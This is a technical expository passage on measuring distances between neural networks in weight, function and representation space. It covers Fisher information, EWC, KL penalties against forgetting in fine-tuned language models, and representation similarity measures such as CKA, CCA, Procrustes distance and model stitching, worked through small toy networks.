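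For A at x = 1, the derivatives with respect to (w1, a1) are (2, 1), so a change in the direction (1, −2) has no first-order effect: 2·1 + 1·(−2) = 0. This is the direction in which rescaling the neuron begins to move the weights. A change in the direction (2, 1) has the largest possible effect for its length. The two directions are equally long, so equal multiples of them are steps of equal length:

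- 0.1 times (1, −2) gives w1 = 1.1 and a1 = 1.8, and the output falls from 2 to 1.98.
- 0.1 times (2, 1) gives w1 = 1.2 and a1 = 2.1, and the output rises from 2 to 2.52.

A step of the same length in parameter space thus changes the output 26 times as much in one direction as in the other. A very small step from A changes the output at x = 1 by between 0 and √5 (about 2.24) times the length of the step, depending on its direction. From C, the change can be up to about 10 times the length of the step. So no single conversion rate between weight distance and function distance exists, even for one input.

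### Fisher information and the natural gradient

For networks that output probabilities, the Fisher information matrix F takes the place of JᵀJ. To compute it, one takes the gradient of ln p(y | x) with respect to the weights, multiplies every pair of its entries, and averages over the inputs x and over outputs y that the model itself generates. A small change δ then gives

KL(p_θ ‖ p_θ+δ) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

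Suppose A's output is the logit of a yes-or-no classifier, so that the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−f)). At x = 1, that probability is 0.88. The Fisher matrix is JᵀJ multiplied by 0.88·0.12, or about 0.105. The direction (1, −2) again has no first-order effect. For the step to w1 = 1.2 and a1 = 2.1, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.013, and the actual value is 0.012.

The natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari developed in the 1990s, uses F to choose training steps. Benjamin and colleagues derive it from a penalty on the change in the output distribution. If g is the gradient of the loss, the best small step minimises

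gᵀδ + (λ/2)·δᵀFδ

Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = −(1/λ)·F⁻¹g. If some parameter directions do not affect the output, F has no inverse. One can then leave those directions out or add a small constant to F's diagonal.

The natural gradient removes the difference in training speed between A and C. In the earlier example, the target for f(1) moved from 2 to 2.1, and one ordinary gradient step took A to 2.05 and C to 3.00. For squared error, we can treat the output as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, so F equals JᵀJ. A natural-gradient step with λ = 1 then takes both networks to about 2.10.

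The difficulty is size. F has a row and a column for every weight, which for GPT-2 Small means about 1.5 × 10^16 entries. Many methods therefore keep only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method against catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns a new task. EWC adds this penalty to the loss on the new task:

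(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

EWC penalizes changes to each weight in proportion to that weight's diagonal Fisher entry, calculated on the old task. But the diagonal leaves out interactions between weights. For A at x = 1 with squared error, the diagonal entries are 4 for w1 and 1 for a1. The sum Σ Fᵢδᵢ² is then 8 for both the changes (1, −2) and (1, 2) to (w1, a1), while the full matrix gives 0 for the first and 16 for the second. So EWC penalizes the first change, a rescaling that hardly affects the function, as much as the second, which affects it a lot.

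### Where the local approximation breaks down

JᵀJ and F describe the function only near the current weights. They can fail badly in at least three ways, and the four-weight network can reproduce all three.

The step may be too long for the first-order approximation to hold. Moving A by the full vector (1, −2) gives w1 = 2 and a1 = 0. The output at x = 1 drops from 2 to 0, while the first-order prediction is no change.

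At the local minimum described earlier, (−1, −1, 0.5, 0.5), every derivative at x = 1 is zero, but raising w1 to 2 switches on a ReLU neuron and changes the output there from 0 to 1.

Fisher entries can also be tiny because the network is very confident. For example, if w1 = 1 and a1 = 10, the classifier above gives "yes" a probability of 0.99995 at x = 1. Changing a1 to −10 makes it equally confident of "no". The quadratic formula gives a KL divergence of 0.009 for this change, but the actual value is 10.0. A small Fisher value thus shows that small parameter changes barely affect the output, but a larger change could still reverse it.

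Running both networks on the probes and comparing their outputs directly avoids these errors. This takes little more compute than ordinary evaluation.

### The 2018 experiments

Benjamin and colleagues made direct measurements of this kind when most methods for preventing forgetting restricted the weights. They trained a convolutional image classifier from three random starting points on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. After each epoch (one pass through the data), they saved the weights and the outputs on one batch of validation images. They then computed the distance between every pair of snapshots, separately for weights and outputs, and drew each set as a two-dimensional map.

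The runs started far apart in parameter space and moved further apart. In function space, they started at almost the same point, since networks with random weights gave nearly the same outputs on average. The runs followed almost the same path at first and separated only late in training. Their final functions therefore differed, although all three runs had a perfect score on the training images and about 50% accuracy on the test images.

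Within a single run, the ratio of function distance to weight distance fell until about epoch 60, around when the test error stopped improving, and then levelled off. The network kept moving in both weight space and function space after that. For most of training, the two distances between consecutive epochs were negatively correlated, so larger weight changes went with smaller function changes. Removing batch normalisation and weight decay altered the details, but the ratio still varied.

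These measurements are useful only if a reasonable number of probes is enough. A few hundred images were usually enough to estimate the L² distance to within a few per cent, but distances between successive epochs needed nearly a thousand. This precision applies to images from the same dataset and would not have helped with the rare positive inputs in the example of A and D.

The forgetting experiment used eight versions of the MNIST digit task, each with the pixels shuffled in its own fixed order. A network with two hidden layers of 400 neurons learned them one after another. Benjamin and colleagues stored 1,024 examples, divided equally among the earlier tasks, together with the network's outputs on them at the end of each task. While the network learned a new task, a penalty on the L² distance between its current and stored outputs on these examples kept the two close.

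With Adam alone, the network had almost completely forgotten the first task by the end. The function penalty preserved performance on that task better than EWC or retraining on the same 1,024 examples. It did not beat synaptic intelligence, another weight penalty, which estimates each weight's importance from how much it contributed to lowering the loss during training. According to *From Weights to Features* (2026), later work showed that this estimate approximates the square root of the Fisher information.

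The comparison somewhat favored the function penalty, because its strength was tuned on this task while the two weight penalties used their published settings. But the function penalty also needed less storage. The additional numbers EWC stores for a network of this size would take as much space as 1,465 MNIST images.

Benjamin and colleagues also tried penalising the function change at every training step of a single task. This helped a recurrent network that read digits one pixel at a time, with either stochastic gradient descent or Adam as the base optimiser. On CIFAR-10, it did no better by the end of training than stochastic gradient descent at the same learning rate.

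### Penalties on weights and outputs in language models

Fine-tuning a language model raises the same problem of forgetting, and developers can again penalise changes in the weights or in the outputs. For small changes, the two penalties are closely related. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) interprets a KL penalty as a prior that favours models with outputs close to the original's, and uses the Fisher matrix to approximate it as a quadratic penalty on the weights. In practice, weight penalties use only the diagonal of this matrix or omit it entirely, and fine-tuning may change the weights too much for the approximation to hold.

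In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 whose answers were new to it, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. The KL penalty compared the model's next-token probabilities on the training data with those of a frozen copy made after one epoch on the familiar questions. The table shows each weight-based method at its best setting and the KL penalty at its standard setting.

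| Method | Accuracy on old facts outside the training data | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.780 | 0.946 |
| Weight decay (pull towards zero) | 0.804 | 0.909 |
| Pull towards the frozen copy's weights | 0.809 | 0.949 |
| EWC | 0.826 | 0.948 |
| LoRA (low-rank updates) | 0.834 | 0.948 |
| KL penalty on outputs | 0.908 | 0.934 |

A stronger EWC penalty raised accuracy on old facts to 0.869 but lowered accuracy on new facts to 0.444. EWC was at a disadvantage because calculating its Fisher entries properly requires the original training data, for which Kaplan and colleagues substituted a sample of facts the model knew. They could not run synaptic intelligence, which had beaten the function penalty in 2018, because it needs a record of the original training.

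A further experiment narrowed down which part of the output distribution matters. The model learned 10,000 invented place names that resembled real ones. A KL penalty on only the 76 most probable tokens at each position reduced the loss of old facts from about 10 percentage points to 3, as much as the full penalty did. A penalty on 76 random tokens gave no improvement.

A weight penalty can also fail because a small movement in parameter space can be enough to change a model's behaviour. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies fine-tuning that suppresses part of a model's behaviour. Pulling the weights towards their original values left the suppression unchanged, but it delayed or prevented the slower loss of the underlying representations.

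In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for the measure that best predicts forgetting. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and images of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many different output distributions solved the task. The table shows, for each measure, the share of the variation in forgetting explained by a quadratic fit (R², where 1 is a perfect fit).

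| Change between the original and the fine-tuned network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned ‖ original) on the new task | 0.93 |
| L² distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight distance with Fisher weighting | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |
| L² distance between activations | 0.55 |

The L² distance between outputs was no better than the Fisher-weighted weight distance, so measuring in function space was not enough. The choice of function distance mattered as much. One possible reason is that the L² distance between two probability distributions cannot exceed √2, while KL divergence has no upper limit and grows sharply when a model assigns almost no probability to an answer it used to give a high probability.

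Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which correct labels would require the smallest KL divergence from the original network. Training on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which is evidence that the divergence helps cause forgetting. The relationship between divergence and forgetting was weaker in language models, with an R² of 0.71.

Later results are less consistent. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) repeated the measurement with two language models of seven and eight billion parameters. On one dataset, larger divergence correlated with more forgetting, but on another the correlation was often negative. Each comparison used only six fine-tuned models, so neither result is strong evidence.

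A network can stay close to its original function during training without an explicit penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs had no such penalty, yet they changed the model's outputs less than supervised fine-tuning did. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the reduced forgetting under reinforcement learning to training on the model's own outputs, not to KL regularisation.

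*Towards Continual Learning* (Chavan, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest counterexample to a simple preference for function-space penalties. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on financial questions and measured its average score on five general benchmarks, including coding and instruction following. Fine-tuning lowered the score from 78.0 to 23.6. Adding a KL penalty on the task responses gave scores of 23.2, 21.3 and 10.6 as the penalty became stronger.

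A restriction on the weights worked much better. Chavan and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to rank the directions in which each weight matrix acts by strength, and allowed updates only in the weakest 1%. In a separate set of runs on the same financial task, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the general score from 81.0 to 23.7, while the restricted version kept it at 82.3. Accuracy on the financial questions was about the same, at 72.3 with ordinary fine-tuning and 73.0 with the restriction. Across model sizes and training methods, the restriction also kept the model's function closer to the original, reducing the KL divergence on general text to between a quarter and a half of its usual value.

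The two fine-tuning studies differ in the direction of the KL divergence, the frozen reference model, the length of the answers and how closely the penalty's probe inputs resembled the test. Both studies computed the penalty only on the fine-tuning data. Kaplan and colleagues tested short factual questions of the same kind, whereas Chavan and colleagues tested abilities that had little to do with finance. *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) points out that a KL penalty on translation data does not constrain a model's behaviour on other prompts. Similarly, a penalty computed only on negative inputs would stay at zero if A turned into D. The mismatch between probe inputs and test inputs probably explains part of the conflict between the two studies, but not why the strongest penalty made forgetting worse.

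Letting the original model generate the probes can widen their range. The KL divergence from the original model to the new one is the average of ln p_old(x) − ln p_new(x) over texts x sampled from the original. Only the second term depends on the new weights, so reducing the divergence amounts to ordinary next-token training on these texts. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) generates them without a prompt and combines this training with the fine-tuning loss. The method does not need the original training data, but a finite sample will contain few examples of anything the model rarely writes unprompted.

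## Measuring distance between representations

The activations of two networks, unlike the outputs of two classifiers, have no shared coordinates, so one cannot subtract them directly. The layers may differ in width, their neurons have no common order, and the axes of a residual stream can be arbitrary. A measure of distance between representations therefore has to ignore some transformations of the activations, and the common measures differ mainly in which transformations they ignore.

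Let X be the matrix of one layer's activations, with a row for each of n probe inputs and a column for each of p neurons, and let Y be the same for a second network. On the inputs 1, −1 and 2, the four small networks give these rows:

| Network | x = 1 | x = −1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| C | (10, 0) | (0, 1) | (20, 0) |

Most measures first centre the activations by subtracting each column's mean. This makes the score unaffected by constant shifts, which the next layer's bias could absorb. After centring, A's first neuron has the values (0, −1, 1) and its second has (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3). The calculations below use centred activations unless otherwise stated.

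### Matching neurons

The most literal approach pairs the neurons, as in Ainsworth and colleagues' activation matching, and averages the correlations within the pairs:

score = max over pairings π of (1/p) Σ corr(Xᵢ, Y_π(i))

The neurons of A and B have an average correlation of −0.87 when paired in the listed order and 1 when paired crosswise. A and C also score 1, because correlation divides out the spread of each neuron. Shifts don't affect the score, and neither do reordering and positive rescaling, which are the two symmetries that every ReLU layer has.

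Matching identifies which neurons in two networks correspond, so a researcher can then test them individually. But one-to-one matching needs layers of equal width, and it misses a neuron whose role is spread over several neurons in the other network. Klabunde and colleagues describe soft matching, which lets one neuron correspond partly to several others and so works for layers of different widths.

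### Procrustes distance

The orthogonal Procrustes problem, which Theus and colleagues solved to align weights, also gives a distance between activations:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖ = √( ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖* )

Here Q ranges over rotations and reflections, the norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and ‖·‖* is the sum of the singular values. Swapping two neurons is a reflection, so the distance from A to B is 0. For A and C, the squared norms are 2.67 and 200.67 and the singular values sum to 22.54, which gives a distance of about 12.6. Most of this distance comes from C's larger scale. If we first divide each matrix by its norm, the distance falls to 0.23, out of a possible √2.

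Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality, so one can use it to cluster many networks or place them on a map. Its weakness is that it ignores all rotations, even in a layer of ReLU neurons, where a rotation would generally change the function the network computes.

### Gram matrices and CKA

Another way to avoid matching coordinates is to compare how each network arranges the inputs relative to one another. The Gram matrix XXᵀ contains the inner product of the activations for each pair of inputs. Before centring, it has the rows (1, 0, 2), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 4) for both A and B, although they differ neuron by neuron. Rotating the activations by Q does not change it, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. It has one row per input regardless of layer width, so layers of different widths are easy to compare.

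Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) is the cosine between two centred Gram matrices, with each matrix written out as one long vector. An equivalent formula uses the activations directly:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a representation does not change the score. The score is 1 for A and B. For A and C it is 501.4 / (2.539 × 200.5), or about 0.985, because C rescales only one of its two neurons.

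CKA can be this high even when the difference is harmful. If we delete A's second neuron, the network outputs 0 for every negative input, yet its CKA with the original A is also 0.985. The Gram matrix changes little because, on these probes, the first neuron has three times the variance of the second and the two are strongly correlated. With many inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, CKA drops to 0.83 for C and 0.82 for the network with the deleted neuron. The score depends heavily on the probes, but on both sets it is nearly the same for a change that preserves the function and one that removes half of it.

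### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max over u and v of corr(Xu, Yv)

CCA then finds further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the final score averages the correlations or their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to either representation does not change the canonical correlations, because the weights u and v can compensate for it. This holds even for maps that stretch some directions more than others. For example, A and C have two canonical correlations, both equal to 1, since multiplying the first neuron by ten is an invertible linear map.

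With only three inputs, though, this result was inevitable. The entries of a centred column sum to zero, so with three inputs every column lies in the same plane. Two linearly independent neurons span that plane, so any two networks with such neurons get perfect canonical correlations. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this problem. Once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, any measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same score to all representations of full rank.

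The argument for ignoring such maps is that the next layer's weights can undo them. According to Klabunde and colleagues, Raghu and others used this argument when they applied CCA to neural networks. Kornblith and colleagues reply that scale affects training. Gradient descent learns fastest along directions in which the inputs vary a lot, and networks trained from different random starts develop similar high-variance directions. CCA gives these directions no more weight than directions that contain only faint noise.

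The formulas make the difference explicit. Let uᵢ be the principal directions of X's centred Gram matrix and λᵢ their eigenvalues, which are proportional to the variance along each direction, and let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. With p as the smaller of the two widths,

mean squared CCA = (1/p) Σ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩²

CKA = Σ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / ( √(Σλᵢ²) · √(Σμⱼ²) )

CCA and CKA both sum over every pair of directions, but CKA weights each pair by the variances of its two directions. SVCCA and PWCCA are variants of CCA that compromise between the two. SVCCA discards the directions of least variance before applying CCA, usually keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. PWCCA weights each canonical correlation by its importance to the original activations.

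Kornblith and colleagues tested the measures on ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. It was 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression from one layer's activations to the other's, and between 1.4% and 15.1% with the CCA measures. This is strong evidence for CKA if one accepts that layers at the same depth should be the most similar. However, the advantage did not hold for transformers, where all the measures did better than chance and one form of CCA was among the best.

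Another finding from CKA did not depend on this assumption. In a network eight times as deep as the original, more than half the layers were very similar to the last one. Kornblith and colleagues confirmed this by training simple classifiers on each layer and finding that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. The sender is the first network up to a chosen layer, with activations h₁(x), and the receiver is the part of the second network after a chosen layer, g₂. The researcher freezes both and trains a simple map S between them to minimise the loss of

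g₂(S(h₁(x)))

A low loss means that the receiver can use the sender's activations after this translation. For the small networks, S can be a 2 × 2 matrix and the target can be the receiver's own function. S swaps the two activations to stitch A into B, multiplies the first by ten to stitch A into C, and leaves both unchanged to stitch A into D. The loss is zero in all three cases.

The result depends on the target. If the target is A's function instead, S can multiply A's first activation by −2 before passing it to D's readout. The stitched network then outputs 2 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, as A does. But D's readout receives the activations −2 and −4, which D's own ReLU neurons cannot produce. A low stitching loss therefore does not show that the receiver's layer represents inputs in the same way as the sender's.

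Something similar may happen in real networks. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, trained all 16 ResNets with one or two blocks in each of four stages on CIFAR-10, and stitched every ordered pair. They found that a sender's layer worked in place of almost any receiver layer at the same or an earlier relative depth, even a distant one. They had expected each layer to work well only in place of layers at a similar depth.

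Hernandez and colleagues offer two explanations for the stitched network's success. Later layers may keep only information about the image's class, which is enough for the task. Or the map may produce unnatural activations that happen to make the receiver give the right answer. To test the second explanation, they trained other maps to reproduce the receiver's usual activations and compared the results. The maps trained on the classification task usually ended up further from those activations, but not by enough to settle the question.

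The accuracy of a stitched network is easier to interpret than a geometric score, and it can be unaffected by noise that the receiver does not use. But a sufficiently powerful map could solve the task by itself. Hernandez and colleagues checked for this with untrained networks, and accuracy stayed low except at a few layers close to the input or output. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) includes among its similarity indices a least-squares fit of S to the receiver's activations. This fit does not depend on the task, but it also does not directly test whether the receiver can use the result.

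The table collects the results for the small networks. The stitching maps are linear, and their target is the receiver's function.

| Measure | Changes it ignores, apart from shifts | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron matching (correlation) | Reordering, positive rescaling of each neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | Rotations and reflections | 0 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Procrustes distance at equal size | The same, and overall scale | 0 | 0.23 | 0 |
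| Linear CKA | Rotations, reflections and overall scale | 1 | 0.985 | 1 |
| Canonical correlation | All invertible linear maps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stitching loss | Whatever the map S can undo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and D count as identical on every row, because no measure of the hidden layer alone can detect a difference in the readout.

### Neurons as axes

Whether a measure should ignore rotations depends on the layer. The axes of a ReLU layer have a special role, even if each neuron doesn't stand for one concept, because ReLU does not commute with rotations. Neuron matching takes these axes into account, but Procrustes distance and CKA ignore rotations. Klabunde and colleagues describe versions of Procrustes distance and CKA by Godfrey and others that ignore only transformations compatible with ReLU.

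The residual stream has no elementwise nonlinearity to fix its axes, so comparing the same coordinate in two independently trained models is meaningless unless their streams are first aligned. Training can still favour particular axes, because Adam sets the step size of each weight separately and normalisation layers learn a separate gain for each coordinate. A coordinate with unusual values may therefore be a real effect of training, even though a rotation could remove it without changing the function the network computes.

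Some representations are designed so that each axis has a fixed meaning. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of word embeddings in which each axis is a scale between opposites, such as bright and dark. A measure that ignored rotations would discard this meaning.

### The choice of inner product

Lengths and angles depend on an inner product, and the function a network computes does not always determine which one to use. In A's hidden layer, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. In C's coordinates they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The angle between two concept directions can therefore differ between two networks that compute the same function.

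Park, Choe and Veitch addressed this problem for the last step of a language model in 2023. The logit of a token is the inner product of the final activation vector h and the token's unembedding vector u. Replacing h by Th and u by (Tᵀ)⁻¹u, for any invertible matrix T, leaves every logit unchanged but alters the angles between unembedding vectors. They therefore proposed a "causal inner product":

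⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Σ⁻¹ v

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. The change of coordinates turns Σ⁻¹ into TΣ⁻¹Tᵀ, so T cancels and the inner product stays the same. This inner product is meant to make concepts that can vary separately, such as a word's language and its gender, perpendicular. The derivation assumes that such concepts are statistically independent across the vocabulary, which may not hold in real vocabularies.

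The matching inner product for two final activation vectors h and k is hᵀΣk, the covariance across the vocabulary of the logits they produce. Two vectors therefore count as similar if they raise and lower the logits of the same tokens. This argument applies only to the final step. Earlier in the model, RMSNorm uses the Euclidean length of the stream, so the Euclidean inner product plays a role in the computation that cannot be seen from the logits. Inside an attention head without rotary position encoding, the angle between two key vectors is arbitrary because the invertible query-key changes can alter it.

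### The ReSi benchmark

Many measures are defensible, so one can test which of them detect known differences. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compares 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy or in individual outputs. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of networks trained with different proportions of random labels, different artificial shortcuts in the data, or different amounts of data augmentation. The last checks whether the similarity between layers of the same network falls as the layers get further apart.

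The table shows a few of the results, first for BERT (a language model) and then for ResNet18 (an image classifier). The output and layer columns give rank correlations, and the shortcut column shows how well similarity separates the groups. A perfect score is 1 in every column.

| Measure | Output differences | Shortcuts | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one neuron matching | −0.01; 0.28 | 0.36; 0.97 | 0.99; 0.01 |
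| Procrustes at equal size | 0.40; 0.24 | 0.43; 1.00 | 0.99; 0.55 |
| Linear CKA | 0.48; 0.30 | 0.38; 1.00 | 0.96; 0.87 |
| SVCCA | 0.47; 0.21 | 0.36; 0.55 | 0.64; 0.20 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | 0.54; 0.36 | 0.64; 1.00 | 0.96; 0.55 |

For each input, the last measure lists the k nearest inputs in each representation, then divides the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one. It ranked first overall for images. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes distance never ranked first but was consistently in the top half, so it is a reasonable default.

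Preprocessing also matters because it can remove information about what the networks have learned. For BERT models trained with random labels, Procrustes distance separated the groups with a score of 0.86 when it kept the overall scale of the representations and 0.49 when it removed the scale.

ReSi compares representations from the final hidden layer in all tests except the one on layer order, so a measure's high rank is little evidence of how well it works on earlier layers. In the output tests, no measure can fully track output differences, because networks with identical representations can have different last layers, as A and D do. The best correlations with output differences in the table are only moderate.

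### High-variance directions, outliers and noise

Because CKA weights each pair of directions by the product of their variances, a few strong directions can determine the score. *Geometric Stability* (2026) removed only the strongest principal direction from a representation and found that its CKA with the original fell from 1.0 to 0.27. In other experiments, keeping only the 300 strongest directions left CKA at 0.972 for image models and 0.993 for language models. This weighting is useful if the strong directions carry the content of interest, but CKA will barely change when a weak direction changes, even if later layers rely on that direction.

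A single input can have the same effect. Suppose two layers of ten neurons have independent random activations for 1,000 inputs, so CKA is about 0.01. Making one input's activations a hundred times longer in both layers raises CKA to about 0.98, though the layers are otherwise unrelated. Davari and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, explain this sensitivity to outliers mathematically. They also show that CKA responds to changes that keep the classes linearly separable, and that one can change its value substantially with little effect on what a network does. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) likewise found that CKA fell steadily as part of a representation was shifted further, even though the shift didn't affect separability.

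Irrelevant noise can also lower the CKA score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two copies of a k-dimensional representation and adds strong noise, spread over many neurons, to one of them. With P inputs, CKA is then at most about √(k/P). For ten dimensions and 10,000 inputs, this bound is about 0.03, even though both copies still contain the original signal.

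Duplicate neurons are a further problem. Replacing a ReLU neuron with 100 copies and dividing its readout weight among them preserves the function but changes the Gram matrix as if the neuron's activation had been multiplied by ten. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication can reduce the linear CKA between two networks with the same function to zero. It also shows that a high linear CKA implies a high Procrustes similarity after rescaling.

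CKA and the nearest-neighbour measures disagree partly because they respond differently to changes in the distances between inputs. Stretching all the distances in a way that keeps their order leaves every input's neighbours the same, but *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that it can change CKA. Two networks can therefore give every input the same nearest neighbours and still fail a test based on CKA.

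*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) shows most directly that CKA can change independently of behaviour. The method changed an image classifier's weights to lower its CKA with the original while holding its outputs nearly fixed on 512 images. CKA fell below the level of an untrained network, but accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Random weight changes that reduced accuracy by the same amount left CKA above 0.98, so damage to the network does not explain the drop in CKA. Ordinary training may never produce such networks, so the result does not show what a low CKA usually means.

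### Too few inputs

Ordinary CKA is biased upwards when there are few inputs relative to neurons. In a wide layer, an input's inner product with itself is much larger than its inner products with other inputs. The Gram matrices of two unrelated networks therefore both have large diagonals, which makes the networks look similar. If the activations are independent random numbers and both layers have p neurons, the expected score is roughly p/(n + p), where n is the number of inputs. For 1,000 neurons, this gives 0.91 with 100 inputs and 0.09 with 10,000, although the true similarity is zero in both cases.

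Klabunde and colleagues recommend a debiased estimator, especially when there are fewer inputs than neurons. It corrects for the contribution of the diagonal, so unrelated random layers score close to zero on average. It is still sensitive to outliers and high-variance directions.

### High CKA between unrelated language models

CKA has a practical use in checking whether one language model derives from another. An existing method called REEF computes the CKA between the two models' activations, which protects it from someone who reorders or rescales neurons to hide a model's origin. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, confirmed this protection, with scores of 1.0000 after such changes. But they found that CKA was unreliable for comparing different models:

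| Models | Relationship | CKA | FNF score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B and Llama 3-8B | Unrelated | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B | Unrelated | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B | Same family | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B | Both derive from Llama 2 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2-7B-chat and Amber | Unrelated | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B and Solar-10.7B | Solar derives from Mistral | 0.32 | 0.57 |

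No CKA threshold separates the related pairs from the unrelated ones, because the two highest scores are between unrelated models and the lowest is between a model and its descendant. Heavy pruning, which removes part of a model, lowered CKA even more. After one method removed half of Vicuna's parameters, the pruned model's CKA with the original was 0.0012.

The last column gives the score that Liu and colleagues propose instead. They find groups of neurons that tend to be active together, average each group's activity at every token, and use rank correlations to compare how this activity rises and falls in different models. The score separates the six pairs above, but it is the largest of 4,096 correlations, so even unrelated models tend to score above zero. Qwen2.5-7B and the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family scored 0.46, below the 0.5 that Liu and colleagues regard as strong.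 Independent researchers need to test the method.

A few tokens or a few strong directions could have inflated the high CKA scores. Unrelated models may also place similar texts close together simply because the texts are similar. Or the models may in fact have learned similar representations from overlapping training data. In that case CKA would be measuring similarity correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat that similarity as evidence of descent.

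## Whether the same function implies the same representation

Of the small networks, A and C compute the same function from different activations, while A and D compute different functions from the same activations. Theiss and colleagues call this combination a double dissociation. It shows that two common inferences do not hold in general. Researchers often infer that networks that behave alike also represent their inputs alike. They also commonly infer the converse, as when neuroscientists conclude that a network works like part of the brain because its activations resemble recordings from that part. But four hand-built networks do not show how far the representations of larger networks can differ, or whether training produces such differences.

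### Linear networks with arbitrary hidden layers

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out exactly how hidden representations can differ between linear networks with one hidden layer that compute the same function. Such a network computes W2W1x, and its hidden activations are h = W1x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W1 by QW1 and W2 by W2Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but turns h into Qh. The inner product of the activations h and k for two inputs changes from hᵀk to hᵀQᵀQk. If the activations span the hidden layer, the Gram matrix of these inner products stays the same only when Q is a rotation or reflection. The hidden layer can also carry information about the input that the task does not need, as long as the readout ignores or cancels it.

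Braun and colleagues give an example in which each input is a random vector standing for an item, and the target gives the item's place in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve this task perfectly while the hidden representations of the items form the shape of an elephant. The Gram matrix of these representations had a clear structure, but it did not reflect the hierarchy. Braun and colleagues call such representations task-agnostic, because the Gram matrix depends on which of many equivalent weight settings the network has. In a task-specific representation, the training data alone determine the Gram matrix.

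This freedom affects a common test in neuroscience, which uses linear regression to predict one system's activity from another's. In simulations, prediction quality depended mainly on whether the representations were task-agnostic or task-specific, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function. Task-agnostic layers predicted activity well even in networks that computed a different function, because these layers kept input information that the task did not need.

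### Noise in the inputs and in the weights

Because so many hidden layers can compute the same function, the function alone does not explain why trained networks often have representations that reflect their task. Braun and colleagues tested whether such representations reduce error on new data or make networks more robust to noise in the inputs or the weights. Error on new data and robustness to input noise depend only on the product W2W1, which Q does not change, so neither gives a reason to prefer one hidden layer over another.

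Unlike input noise, weight noise affects the first neurons of A and C differently. Adding noise ξ to the input x = 1 changes the output by 2ξ in both networks, provided the noisy input stays positive. If small, independent noise of the same size is added to each weight instead, the mean squared output error is proportional to the curvature calculated earlier, so it is about twenty times as large in C as in A. The error is lowest when the neuron's two weights are equal, so only one of the neuron's infinitely many possible scales is the most robust to weight noise.

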